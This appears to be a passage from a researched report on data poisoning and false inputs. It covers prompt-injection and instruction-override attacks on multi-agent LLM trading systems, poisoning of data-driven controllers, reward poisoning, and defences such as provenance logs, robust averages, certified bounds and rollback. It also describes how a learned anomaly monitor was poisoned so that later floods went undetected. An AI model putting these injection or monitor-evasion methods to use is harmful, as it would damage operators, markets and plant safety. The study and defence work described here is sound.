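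To imitate an outside attacker, the team replaced 10% of the articles that the news analyst retrieved with invented stories, such as reports of record earnings. This turned 35 of the 183 decisions (19.1%) into purchases. Invented bad news produced sales on 21.8% of the days when a sale was possible. In a separate attack, the team added hidden instructions to 10% of the social media posts. Three other attacks changed the instructions or input of an agent inside the system, which an outsider normally couldn't do.

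| Attack | Inside access needed | Success, buying | Success, selling | Average effect per attempt | Typical effect when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented news articles | No | 19.1% | 21.8% | +$4 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in social media posts | No | 24.0% | 29.8% | −$30 | $0 |
| One researcher told to argue for the target | Yes | 53.3% | 41.9% | −$60 | $0 |
| Trader told to do the opposite of the evidence | Yes | 13.8% | 18.0% | +$40 | −$85 |
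| Risk manager told to suspend its rules | Yes | 98.9% | 95.5% | −$43 | $0 |

The last two columns give the change in the final value of a $100,000 portfolio, with the median as the typical effect. Small differences between the success rates mean little, because the rates for attacks in this group typically varied by about seven percentage points when the researchers repeated part of the experiment.

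The attack's success rate for buying rose more slowly than the share of false articles. When the researchers replaced 40% of the articles instead of 10%, the rate rose from 19.1% to 28.4%. At 80% it was only 30.6%, or 56 of the 183 days. This was probably partly because the other analysts still received accurate information. The crudeness of the forgeries may also have limited the attack, since each invented article kept the sentiment score of the one it replaced, so a positive story could carry a negative score. The results varied widely between stocks. At 10%, the attack worked on 12 of Microsoft's 22 available days but on only 3 of Tesla's 61. For Microsoft, it worked less often at 80% than at 10%.

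The experiment also gives the attacker slightly more power than an outsider has, because the false articles replace genuine ones instead of adding to them. This makes little difference when 10% of the articles are false. But to reach 80% without deleting any genuine articles, an attacker would need to publish four false ones for every genuine one and get the system to retrieve them all.

### Votes and final decisions

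Na and colleagues then tested whether a majority vote could stop a corrupted analyst. They gave one vote each to three analysts, who studied prices, news and social media. In principle, two uncorrupted analysts should outvote a corrupted one. The vote stopped almost all attacks meant to make the system sell. These attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time with invented news and 1.6% of the time with instructions hidden in social media posts.

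When the attacker wanted it to buy, the same attacks succeeded 44.2% and 51.2% of the time, because the honest analysts often disagreed. If the votes would have been buy, hold and hold, changing one hold to buy gives buying two of the three votes. On 44.6% of the days that the attacker could change, at least one honest analyst already wanted to buy, which nearly matches the success rate for invented news. When the attacker corrupted both the news and social media analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%.

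A vote therefore protects the system only if the honest analysts agree with one another. A market of separate firms has the same problem. If half the programs are already close to buying, a false report has to influence only a few more to cause a large wave of purchases.

Other arrangements were also vulnerable. When one agent combined all the analysts' reports into a decision, the invented news led to a purchase on 23.6% of the available days, about half the rate under voting. But relying on one agent also gives an attacker a single target. In the main system, an attacker who could alter the risk manager's input controlled the decision almost every time, regardless of the quality of the other agents' work.

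Wang and Saxena found a larger benefit from a separate reviewing stage. When three analysts reported to an agent that combined their views for a trader, the system changed its decision in 9% of attacks. When the analysts instead debated one another and the trader saw the whole debate, the system changed its decision in 74% of attacks, about the same as a single agent. The false story appeared in the analysts' work in both cases. The reviewing stage seems to have helped because it passed on a cautious summary instead of a confident consensus. These tests covered only eight stocks and five messages, and the results of Na and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on the model, the type of attack and its direction.

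### Why a changed decision may cost nothing

The attack on the risk manager changed almost every decision but typically cost nothing, partly because Na and colleagues measured the financial effect on a simulated portfolio that is always either entirely in cash or entirely in one asset. If the portfolio is in cash and an attack changes "hold" to "sell", there is nothing to sell, so the attack counts as a success but the portfolio does not change. The same is true of an instruction to buy when the money is already invested.

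Even a real change in the portfolio may not cause a loss. Suppose an attack makes the program buy three days earlier than it otherwise would. The program ends up about $2,000 worse off if the price falls 2% in those three days, or about $2,000 better off if it rises 2%. The attacker chose when the program bought but did not know what the price would do next, so gains and losses tend to cancel over many attempts.

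The attacks in the other experiments also did not reliably reduce returns. In the Bitcoin test, the strongest attack lowered the agent's return only from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other attacks that Liu and colleagues used for comparison changed between 9 and 13 decisions and raised the return to between about 40% and 53%. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, one false report left the victim slightly richer on average. Repeated false reports that encouraged buying earned the victim an extra $1,309 on $10,000 of its own money, mostly because one stock happened to rise strongly. Repeated false reports of bad news cost it $309.

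A long campaign can still do damage. Na and colleagues compared their systems with an investor who bought each asset at the start and held it. Without an attack, the voting system did 12.27 percentage points better than this investor. With invented good news every day, the margin fell to 0.27 points. A likely explanation is that the voting system normally stayed in cash, because it signalled a buy on only 11 of 305 occasions, and so avoided losses as prices fell. The false news made it buy early, and because it almost never signalled a sale, it then behaved like the buy-and-hold investor. In a quarter when prices rose, the same attack might have made it money.

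An attacker who knows that a false story will make many agents buy can profit by buying first and selling to them at a higher price. This requires money and a trading account, and it works only if the agents' purchases raise the price.

### What a replay of old prices leaves out

All four of these simulations replay historical prices, so the next price is the same whether the agent buys, sells or does nothing. This fixes the loop gain at zero. The results can therefore show that a false headline changes a decision, but not whether the market would enlarge or correct the error.

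In a real market, the first purchases would raise the price, and programs that follow rising prices might then buy too. Suppose $2 million of purchases raises the price of a thinly traded stock by 0.1%, and each program buys another $160 of it for every 0.1% rise. With 10,000 programs, a 0.1% rise leads to $1.6 million of further purchases, which raise the price by another 0.08%. The loop gain is then 0.8, and with 12,500 programs it reaches 1. These numbers are invented. To estimate the real loop gain, the experiments would have to measure how many programs respond, how strongly they respond to one another's trades, and how much liquidity the stock has.

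Wang and Saxena found that a successful false report led their agent to trade about $16,000 of stock, roughly 80% of what it could afford. If 10,000 similar agents did this together, they would trade $160 million. That could move a small company's share price sharply, but it would take about 256,000 such agents to match the $4.1 billion sale that preceded the flash crash.

An agent that spends 80% of its money at once also has little left to spend as the price rises. Such agents' first purchases would be large, but a long rise would require other traders to buy too. If those traders instead recognised the false story and sold, the price would fall back, as it did in April 2025.

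Replays leave out both the amplification and these corrections. They contain no denials, trading halts or traders who profit by betting against the error. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Na and colleagues charge the agents trading fees, which would be higher for an agent that often changes its decisions. A better test would put many agents in a simulated market where their orders set the price, then compare the effect of a false headline with and without traders who check the news. Wang and Saxena suggest using such a simulator to find how many agents it would take to cause a cascade.

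### When a false report changes what a program learns

Na and colleagues call their false articles "data poisoning", but neither they nor Wang and Saxena retrained a model on the false text, so their experiments did not directly test how easily an outsider could change what a program learns. The Bitcoin agent kept news in a memory that it used later, but Liu and colleagues did not separately measure the lasting effect of a false story.

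The three false reports moved share prices, but none is a documented case of poisoned training data making a market unstable. Traders and programs could react to the reports immediately, without first learning from them. Firms rarely publish their models or training records, so outsiders would struggle to recognise poisoning if it happened.

Na and colleagues cite a real loss caused by an attack on a trading agent. In March 2025, an attacker gained unauthorised access to the control panel of a cryptocurrency agent called AIXBT and made it send away 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. The incident shows that people will attack such agents for money, but the attacker used access to the control panel rather than corrupting training data from outside.

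What a program would learn from a false headline depends on how far ahead it forecasts prices. If it forecasts a day ahead, it would learn from the 2013 tweet that reports of explosions have little lasting effect, because prices recovered the same day. It might then react less to the next false report, and perhaps to a true one as well. If it forecasts three minutes ahead, it would learn from the same tweet that such reports cause sharp falls, which was accurate in 2013 even though the explosions never happened.

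Suppose the program has learned from 19 genuine reports, which were followed by an average fall of 0.5% within three minutes. One false report followed by a 1% fall raises the average to 0.525%, which makes the program's predicted fall 5% larger. In the imaginary market described earlier, the learned response had to rise by about 31% to start a runaway. An attacker would need nine false reports, each causing a 1% fall, to raise this program's response by that much. Other traders would probably stop believing the false reports by the third or fourth one.

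## How poisoned data can make a controller unstable

The trading experiments replayed fixed prices, so they could not show whether a market would amplify a changed decision. Control engineers can answer the same question exactly for simple machines, because a machine's equations describe how it responds to its controller. They can use these equations to calculate whether a false record pushes the loop gain past 1.

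### Designing a controller from records

Suppose a chemical reactor should stay at a target temperature. The reaction speeds up as it gets warmer, so any deviation from the target grows by 10% a minute unless something corrects it. If x is the current deviation in degrees, and u is how many degrees the controller's heating or cooling changes the temperature over the next minute, the next deviation is 1.1x + u. The rule u = −1.1x removes the whole deviation in one minute.

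Engineers traditionally find the number 1.1 from physics, or by fitting a model to test records, and then work out the rule. Data-driven control calculates the rule directly from the records, without a model. Suppose the records include two one-minute tests. In the first, the reactor started 1 degree too hot, the controller did nothing, and the deviation grew to 1.1 degrees. In the second, the reactor started on target and one unit of heat left it 1 degree too hot.

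If the reactor is linear, meaning that effects add up and grow in proportion to their causes, the designer can combine these tests. Adding −1.1 times the second test to the first gives a test that starts at 1 degree, uses −1.1 units of heat and ends at 0. The rule is therefore u = −1.1x, which the designer found without writing an equation for the reactor. Real methods do the same with more records and several measurements at once.

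Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, explain that the direct method is appealing because accurate models of large systems such as power grids are increasingly impractical to build. But engineers who don't build a model also lose a chance to notice records that make no sense.

### False readings in a running plant

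Most earlier research on false sensor data dealt with plants in operation. A power company, for example, estimates the state of its grid from meter readings and checks whether they agree. Suppose 100 megawatts flow into a substation and leave on two lines, 60 on one and 40 on the other. If an attacker raises the first line's reading to 70, the readings no longer balance and the software flags an error. If the attacker also raises the incoming reading to 110, the readings balance again and this check doesn't detect the change.

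Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can systematically construct such consistent errors. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying 10 meters was enough in most cases to set one estimated quantity to a wrong value of the attacker's choice. They noted that an attack could be difficult in practice because the layout changes often, many meters are in protected places, and experienced operators might notice something odd. Their method also relies on a simplified linear model that is less accurate for large grids.

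Stuxnet, the computer worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used false readings in a real attack. It recorded 21 seconds of normal operating data, such as pressures and temperatures, and replayed them in a loop during the sabotage. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, this kept the operators unaware of the damage. An early version raised the pressure in the centrifuges and a later one made them spin too fast, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*. The damage is less certain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* discusses the loss of about 1,000 machines, but covers only what inspection data would imply if Stuxnet did attack the plant.

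Neither case is data poisoning, because the grid software applies fixed equations to the latest readings, and Stuxnet issued harmful commands itself instead of training a controller to issue them. Stuxnet also ran inside the plant, so its creators were not outsiders in the sense used here.

Like spoofed orders, false readings become data poisoning if they are stored and a learning system later trains on them. If an attacker replays old measurements while the commands change, the recorded data make the machine seem to barely respond to its controls. A controller designed from those data would issue commands that are much too strong, and would continue to do so after the live readings were correct again.

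### Why a shift of 2 always works

Digge and colleagues study an attacker who changes the recorded measurements but not the recorded commands. The changes make the reactor appear to follow (1.1 + d)x + u instead of 1.1x + u, where d is the shift the attacker introduces. They prove that if d is 2 or more in size, every controller that would stabilise the apparent system leaves the real one unstable. The attacker does not need to know the number 1.1 or how the designer will choose the controller.

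With d = −2, the attacker changes one number in the two test records. The first test's recorded result changes from 1.1 to −0.9, and the second's stays the same because that test started on target. To bring the combined result to 0, the designer adds 0.9 times the second test, which gives the rule u = 0.9x. The designer expects this rule to remove a deviation in one minute, but in the real reactor the next deviation is 1.1x + 0.9x, or 2x. A deviation of 0.01 degrees therefore doubles every minute and exceeds 10 degrees after ten minutes.

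No other rule of the form u = kx would have helped. The designer calculates that each minute multiplies the deviation by s = 1.1 + d + k, and accepts the rule only if s lies between −1 and 1. The real factor is 1.1 + k, which equals s − d. If d is −2, the real factor is s + 2, which lies between 1 and 3, so deviations grow. If d is +2, the real factor is s − 2, which lies between −3 and −1, so the temperature swings above and below the target by growing amounts. These ranges don't depend on the number 1.1, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

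The proof for several measurements is similar. A linear system has patterns of deviation, called modes, and each step multiplies a mode by a fixed factor. The attack makes the apparent factor of every mode differ from the real one by d. If the designer brings all the apparent factors below 1 in size, all the real ones are above 1 in size.

Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a standard simulated batch reactor with four measured quantities and two controls. The designer had records of 15 steps with random commands, and the attacker used d = −2. The design software reported no problem and found a controller that stabilised the apparent reactor. With the same controller, the deviations of the simulated real reactor grew exponentially. The attack also worked when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.05 while collecting the data, with commands of up to 1. Larger errors required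 a larger shift.

A change in what the designer learned pushed the loop gain past 1, which is direct evidence of amplification, at least in simulation. None of the crashes described earlier provided such evidence.

### Smaller shifts

Digge and colleagues also prove that a shift of 2 is the exact threshold for this kind of attack. With any smaller shift, at least one controller stabilises both the apparent system and the real one. But the designer doesn't know about the attack and may not choose such a controller.

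Suppose d is −0.5, so the reactor appears to follow 0.6x + u. A designer who wants to remove the whole deviation in one step chooses u = −0.6x. The real factor is then 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the reactor settles, though more slowly than expected. Another designer might accept a factor of 0.6 to spare the equipment. Judging by the records, the reactor already shrinks deviations at that rate, so this designer installs no correction. The real factor is then 1.1, and a deviation of 0.01 degrees passes 10 degrees after 73 minutes.

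The real factor is the designer's target minus d, so with d = −0.5 every target from 0.5 up to 1 fails. That is a quarter of the range from −1 to 1 that the designer would consider stable. The share that fails is half the size of d, so it reaches 100% when the size of d reaches 2. An attacker who can guess which targets the designer tends to choose may therefore need a much smaller shift than the theorem requires.

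Digge and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the change. Their attack shifts every mode equally, although one growing mode is enough to make a system unstable. An attacker who could estimate which modes would be closest to instability might shift only those. They leave this for future research.

### Attacks on a particular design method

In an earlier study, *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) assumed that the attacker does know the design method. They attacked virtual reference feedback tuning, a widely used technique. The designer specifies how the controlled machine should behave, and the method searches for the controller that would best explain the recorded commands if the machine had behaved that way. The attacker changes the recorded commands and measurements so that the resulting controller fits the original records as badly as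 possible.

The simulations used a flexible mechanical transmission and 512 records. The designer sent the machine a short pulse in one test and random commands in the other. The attacker had separate limits on changes to the commands and to the measurements, each a percentage of that signal's overall size. The table gives the share of 512 simulations in which the controlled machine became unstable.

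| Limit on changes to commands | Limit on changes to measurements | Unstable after pulse test | Unstable after random test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 34.4% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.78% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.56% | 88.9% |

Random noise of up to 20% in the commands did little harm to the controller's performance. The harm from poisoning therefore came from the pattern of the changes, and accidental errors of the same size would be unlikely to cause it.

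After the pulse test, allowing larger changes to the measurements sometimes made instability much rarer. This can happen because the attacker was trying to maximise the fitting error, and a badly fitting controller can still be stable. An attacker who aimed directly at instability might have caused it more often, so these percentages are not upper limits.

When the attacker could not change the recorded commands, at most 0.2% of the simulations became unstable. The reactor example suggests why commands matter. If the attacker doubles the recorded heating, each unit seems to change the temperature by only half a degree. The designer sees 1.1x + 0.5u and chooses u = −2.2x. The real factor is then 1.1 − 2.2 = −1.1, so the controller overcorrects by a little more each time.

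These results seem partly reassuring, because designers choose the test commands themselves and can compare the stored ones with their own copy. Russo and Proutiere recommend strict checks on the command data for this reason. They also attacked a second method, which calculates the rule directly from combinations of records, and found it less robust. In preliminary results on the same batch reactor that Digge and colleagues later used, attackers who changed only the measurements, which checks on the commands would not reveal, could cause instability even with a limit of 0.001 on the changes.

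The study also casts doubt on varied test commands as a defence, although they give the designer more information. In the table, the strongest attacks caused far more instability after the random test than after the less informative pulse. Russo and Proutiere prove an upper bound on the attacker's influence that shrinks as the information improves. However, the bound limits how far the controller's parameters can move, and even a small movement may be enough to make a machine unstable.

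### Changing the goal

An attacker may want a machine to run smoothly while doing the wrong thing. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on learners that use a fixed set of records to estimate how the system moves and how much reward each action earns. The attacker knows the learning method and can read all the records, but can change only the rewards.

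In one control experiment, a simulated vehicle was supposed to drive from (1, 1) to (0, 0). Its controller was trained on 400 records of random driving, with higher rewards when the vehicle was close to its destination and used little force. The attacker changed the rewards so that the learned controller drove the vehicle close to (0, 1) instead. Measured as the square root of the sum of squares, the changes had a size of 0.73, about 0.65% of the original rewards' size of 112.94.

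The vehicle remained stable. The attack did not change the records of its movement, so the designer still estimated its dynamics as accurately as before. The learned controller consisted of a response to the vehicle's position and speed plus a constant push. The attack altered the constant push but left the response, and therefore the loop gain, almost unchanged. The experiment is therefore good evidence of leverage but not of amplification. A steady error like this could still cause a crash if something stood at the wrong destination.

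Ma and colleagues also proved that an attacker can teach a learner any policy by changing the rewards, provided the learner has a finite list of situations and actions and the records cover every combination. For controllers like the vehicle's, the attacker can teach only policies that are optimal under some permitted scoring of position and force.

### Disturbing the machine while someone learns

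A person can also mislead a learner by acting on the machine during the tests, without editing any records. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) mostly considers this as a defence. In its model, an attacker with access to some of an aircraft's controls is learning from data how best to disturb it. The defender, who knows the aircraft's equations, temporarily adds extra control movements. The attacker's measurements are accurate, but they include the effect of these movements, so the attacker learns a strategy for an aircraft that will behave differently once the movements stop.

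In simulations on a linear model of a benchmark aircraft, the defender tried to make the attacker learn to do nothing. In the main test, nine of the ten numbers in the attacker's rule were less than 28% of the values it would have learned from honest data. In another test, the attacker would have learned from honest data how to make the aircraft unstable, but the attack it actually learned did not do so. The defender had to know the attacker's aims but not its learning algorithm. Two algorithms both converged on the weaker attack the defender had calculated in advance.

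Fotiadis and colleagues briefly describe the reverse case, in which an attacker disturbs a machine while its operator learns to control it. They argue that this case is mathematically easier, provided the attacker can push the machine only in ways that the operator also can. In the reactor example, the attacker would remove half a degree for every degree of deviation during the tests. The accurate records would then show 0.6x + u, the same as records falsified with d = −0.5. A designer satisfied with that factor would again add no correction, and deviations would start to grow once the attacker stopped.

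This requires the attacker to know the machine's equations well and to have access to its controls, or to something else that affects it as strongly. An operator normally knows more about the machine than an attacker does, but people often choose data-driven control because they lack a good model, so that advantage may be small.

### What the theorem requires

The attacker in the work of Digge and colleagues must be able to change measurements during recording, in transit or in storage. An outsider who can only add data to a stream cannot do this, so the theorem supports the claims of leverage and amplification but not the claim of access. An intruder who reached the plant's computers might find it simpler to change the controller itself. Poisoning would make more sense if the records were easier to reach than the controller, for instance because the operator had sent them to a contractor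 for analysis.

The attacker also has trouble making the records look plausible. The simplest version of the attack changes only the measurement at the end of each test step. This works if the designer stores each step separately. In a continuous record, however, the end of one step is the start of the next, so the false end value would not match the true start value. Digge and colleagues solve this with a second version that carries each false value forward into the next step, which keeps the whole sequence consistent.

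They describe the resulting records as difficult to detect, but their own simulation gives reason to doubt this. The false record moved far from the true one after a few steps, and the changes grew exponentially. The equations for their reactor imply that the fastest-growing mode in the true record multiplies by about 1.22 per step, or roughly 20-fold over the 15 steps. In the false record, the fastest-growing mode multiplies by about −1.58 per step, so it changes sign every step and grows almost a thousandfold over the same period.

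The attacker would have the same problem with most machines. Suppose a tank's deviation from its target shrinks by 10% each minute without control, so its factor is 0.9. The false record shows a factor of −1.1 with d = −2 and 2.9 with d = +2. In both cases the tank appears to run away from its target, and someone who has worked with it for years would probably notice that the record is wrong. The proof shows that this always happens, because a shift large enough to push every stable factor outside the range from −1 to 1 also pushes out the factor of any mode of the real machine that settles by itself.

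In the invented reactor, a shift of d = −2 avoids this growth because it changes the apparent factor from the real 1.1 to −0.9. But the false record then shows a reactor that is 1 degree too hot becoming 0.9 degrees too cold a minute later without any cooling. The resulting rule, u = 0.9x, adds heat whenever the reactor is too hot, and any engineer who read it would reject it. With d = +2, the rule is u = −3.1x, which at least pushes the temperature in the right direction, but the false record would show deviations more than tripling every minute. An absurd rule would be harder to recognise with dozens of measurements, and in a fully automatic process perhaps nobody would read it.

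The theorem also assumes that the system is linear and that the designer can measure its full state. Real machines are often close to linear near their operating point but not far from it. A valve, for example, can't open beyond 100%. If a bad controller pushes the valve to that limit, a tank that settles by itself may swing between two extremes instead of running away. The invented reactor could still run away, because its deviations grow even without a controller.

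Digge and colleagues analyse a designer who learns from the data only once. If the controller keeps learning, the records of its own failure are strong evidence against the false ones. Suppose it learned from 15 false records, each with a starting deviation of about 1 degree, and then made a deviation of 0.01 degrees grow to about 10 degrees over ten minutes. As with the price predictor, each record is weighted in proportion to the square of its starting value, so the ten new records have a total weight of about 35, compared with 15 for the false ones. If it is already known how strongly heating affects the reactor, refitting on all 25 records raises the estimated factor from −0.9 to about 0.5. The new rule is u = −0.5x, the real factor becomes 0.6, and the reactor starts to settle.

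In this example, the controller's actions produce new data that correct the error, because the reactor's dynamics, unlike a market's, do not depend on what the controller has learned. But the correction may come too late if 10 degrees is enough to damage the reactor. It fails if the attacker also falsifies the new records, or if the operator's software discards large deviations as sensor faults, since those records would have corrected the controller.

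## Checking the data and watching the system

A controller that keeps learning may eventually use new records to correct what it learned from false ones, but only after the machine has malfunctioned. Operators would rather find the false records before the system learns from them. If they can usually do this, the claim that safeguards act too late is weak. They often have time, because a firm that refits its model every night has until the evening to check the morning's records.

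### Tracing where records came from

One defence is to track each record's source, any later changes to it, and who made them. The main official advice on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends keeping this history in a signed log, called a provenance database. Staff can add entries but can't alter old ones.

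The agencies also recommend hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. Someone who publishes a training dataset as a list of web addresses can also publish a hash of each page, so that anyone who later downloads the pages can discard those that no longer match. This would stop an attacker who buys expired domains from the list and replaces their content. The agencies estimate that this attack costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some.

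A matching hash shows that a page has not changed, but the page may have been false from the start. Text that a developer collects by crawling the web has no earlier version to compare it with. Provenance records help even less against spoofed orders in a market. The records of these orders are authentic, because the orders reach the trading firm through the exchange's own data feed with the correct time, size and price.

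In a plant, signed sensor readings would expose the attack that Digge and colleagues studied if the attacker changed them in transit or in storage, but not if the sensor itself sent false readings. Provenance records also help after an attack, because an operator who finds one bad source can look up everything else that came from it.

### Unusual records and robust averages

The agencies advise operators to find and remove statistically unusual records before each round of training. This prevents an attacker from using extreme records, which are the most efficient option. In the price predictor described earlier, one record in which a move of 11.5 ticks followed another of the same size had as much effect as 132 ordinary records. If the firm discards every record with a move above three ticks, the attacker needs 15 of the largest permitted records to achieve the same effect.

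The filter does not catch the 132 ordinary records, because each shows a one-tick move like those in thousands of genuine records. It also removes genuine extremes, so a firm that discards its most volatile trading days will train its model on data with no examples of a crash.

An operator can use a calculation that unusual records barely affect, instead of removing those records. Suppose nine tests measure how many degrees one unit of heat adds to the reactor, with results of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Their mean and their median (the middle value) are both 1.0. If an attacker adds a tenth result of −5, the mean drops to 0.4 but the median stays at 1.0.

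The difference matters because the designer divides by this estimate to set the cooling. The reactor's deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 each minute, so a designer who uses the median applies 1.1 units of cooling per degree of deviation, which removes the deviation completely. A designer who uses the mean applies 1.1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.75 units. The next deviation is then 1.1 − 2.75 = −1.65 times the last, so the temperature swings further from its target each minute.

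With eight false results of −5 among 17, the median is still 0.8, which keeps the reactor stable. With nine among 18, the two middle values are −5 and 0.8, and the median falls to −2.1. An estimate's breakdown point is the share of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate without limit. It is one half for the median, whereas a single false record can move the mean by any amount.

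The median does not suit the price predictor, where each record is either a continuation, counted as +1, or a reversal, counted as −1. If 52% of moves continued, the mean gives the correct w of 0.04, but the median gives 1. The firm's defence would therefore make the program respond 25 times too strongly. Robust averages such as the median work best where genuine records cluster around one value, as repeated measurements of a machine do, but short-term price patterns usually consist of a slight imbalance between two large groups.

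### Caps and certified ceilings

If an attacker can supply only a share v of the data, the running average that Kloft and Laskov studied can move at most v/(1 − v) radii, provided the detector learns from all the honest messages. An operator can try to enforce such a limit by capping the number of records from each source, but one person can open many accounts or run many websites. For text and images from the web, the agencies suggest trusting a caption only if it appears with the same picture on many different sites. This makes the attack harder but also discards much honest material.

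They also suggest combining the outputs of several different models, because the poison may affect only some of them. This helps little if all the models learn from the same data stream. Majority voting can also fail when the uncorrupted models disagree with each other, as it did with the trading agents Na and colleagues tested.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of harm. Most of these proofs concern an attacker who corrupts a dataset once, before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who watches an online learner and chooses each false record in response.

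In this setting, the learner adjusts its parameters after every record. Each record has the same fixed chance of being false. The attacker, who knows the current parameters and everything that has happened so far, can give a false record any value within a permitted range. Honest records come from a source that does not change.

To find a ceiling on the average harm over a long run, they give every possible state of the learner a score. For each state and each permitted false record, they add the harm in that state to the expected change in the score at the next step. The largest total is a ceiling because the rises and falls in the score cancel out over many steps. Any scoring rule gives a valid ceiling, and the mathematical work is to find a rule that gives a low one.

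An operator can often reduce the largest error an attacker can cause by regularising the learner, but this makes it less accurate when there is no attack. Suppose a learner estimates an average whose true value is 0.2, and 5% of its records are false and differ from the true value by up to 10. The attacker can shift the estimate by up to 0.5 in either direction. A simple form of regularisation divides the estimate by 1.25, which pulls it towards zero. The estimate is then 0.16 without an attack and between −0.24 and 0.56 with one. The largest error falls from 0.5 to 0.44, but the learner is now wrong by 0.04 even without an attack. This method helps only when the true value is close to zero. If the true value were 1, the largest error would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

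Bose and colleagues choose the learner's settings by minimising its ordinary error plus a multiple of the certified ceiling. A larger multiple gives a more cautious learner. They first tune the settings on related tasks, such as using other pairs of digits to prepare a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens.

They tested linear classifiers on digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs, with 1% to 5% of the records poisoned. The damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified ceiling. A cleverer attack might do more damage, so the true worst case lies somewhere between the damage they measured and the ceiling. In another test, the learner predicted people's ratings of chatbot answers, and poorly chosen settings left it much more vulnerable than well-chosen ones. They also report that the tuned defence did significantly better than no defence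 at estimating an average of 20 quantities.

The proofs cover only averages and linear classifiers, and the team leaves neural networks with many layers for future work. The proofs also limit only the average harm over a long period, so one disastrous minute in a quiet year would hardly affect the result. In the proofs, every record has the same chance of being false, so the attacker can't save up false records and send them all at once.

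The most important gap is that the certificate holds only if the learner does not affect the honest data. It therefore does not apply to a trading program that moves prices, because those prices become part of the program's later data.

Feedback also makes a small permitted error more harmful. Suppose a firm could guarantee that at most 1% of the price predictor's records were false. The learned w could then rise from 0.04 to at most 0.0496, and the loop gain in the imaginary market from 0.8 to 0.992. Because the gain would still be below 1, there would be no runaway, but a shock of 0.1%, which previously grew to 0.5%, would grow to 12.5%. An operator would therefore need to keep the loop gain well below 1. Limiting what the model learns can ensure this only if the operator also knows how the market responds.

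### Comparing a new model with an old one

Before putting a newly fitted model into use, an operator can run it beside an older version with fixed parameters. The operator gives both models the same recent inputs and, if their outputs differ too much, keeps the new one out of use until someone has examined it. This comparison measures how much the model's behavior has changed, regardless of whether the training records looked normal.

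However, small changes are hard to distinguish from chance. When the firm fits w to 10,000 honest records, w typically varies by about 0.01 between samples, even if the market has not changed. The difference between two such fits typically varies by about 0.014. The attack on the imaginary market raised w by 0.0125, so the comparison would show nothing unusual. Chance alone would raise w that far in about one refit in ten, so a firm whose model is this sensitive would be in danger even without an attacker.

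With a million records, chance differences shrink to about 0.0014, and the same change in w would stand out. The attacker would also need about 13,200 false records instead of 132. But a window that long contains more old data, so the model would adapt to genuine changes in the market more slowly.

Comparing the current model with last week's can miss a change that builds up over months. Comparing it with an older model would reveal the change, but the market has usually changed too, so the operator has to decide how much of the difference is legitimate. Keeping models of several ages helps, but not against a backdoor, because the old and new models behave alike until an input contains the trigger.

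If the operator finds a problem, the usual remedy is rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, and this requires one saved before the corruption began. If false records started arriving 20 days ago and the operator keeps daily copies for 14 days, every copy may be affected. The operator must also remove the false records from the training window, or the next refit will learn from them again.

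Rollback can't reverse trades or repair equipment. Operators must also decide whether to keep accurate records from the period when the corrupted model was running. The reactor's records are useful because they show how it responds, but a trading program's records describe a market that the program itself distorted, so the firm may have to discard them too.

### When the monitor learns too

Many monitors themselves learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when new data differ. Operators retrain them because normal conditions change, so an attacker can corrupt the monitor during retraining and then attack the system it protects.

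Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested this on a detector of unusual traffic in a large computer network. The detector learned the main patterns of variation in one week's traffic, then flagged any traffic in the following week that did not fit them. The attacker wanted to flood a victim with traffic later without setting off an alarm. During the training week, the attacker added junk traffic along the route the flood would take, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

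The researchers used traffic measured every five minutes on Abilene, a US research network. In the most powerful version of the attack, the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Increasing traffic by an average of 10% raised the share of floods that the detector missed about tenfold, to 38%, and an increase of about 30% raised it above 90%. No real attacker would have this knowledge, but in an earlier test, an attacker who saw only the traffic at the point of entry raised the share from 4% to 24% by adding 10% to the traffic on the poisoned links.

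Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower attack, in which the attacker began with a little junk traffic and added more each week. Each week the operator removed the traffic the detector had flagged and retrained it on the rest. But each new version let through slightly more junk than the last, so more of it stayed in the next week's training data. The slow attack took longer, but it made the detector miss floods at similar rates with much less junk traffic.

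The team tested the slow attack on artificial traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently even without an attack. Such natural change might spoil a slow attack, but it also helps hide one, because gradual poisoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in traffic.

Their replacement detector, ANTIDOTE, measures variation by the records' median distance from their median. The original detector used variance, which squares each record's distance from the mean and so gives extreme records great weight. For the nine reactor tests described earlier, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.12, and a single false result of −5 raises it to 1.8, while the median distance stays at 0.1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm level with medians, so extreme records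 can't raise it much.

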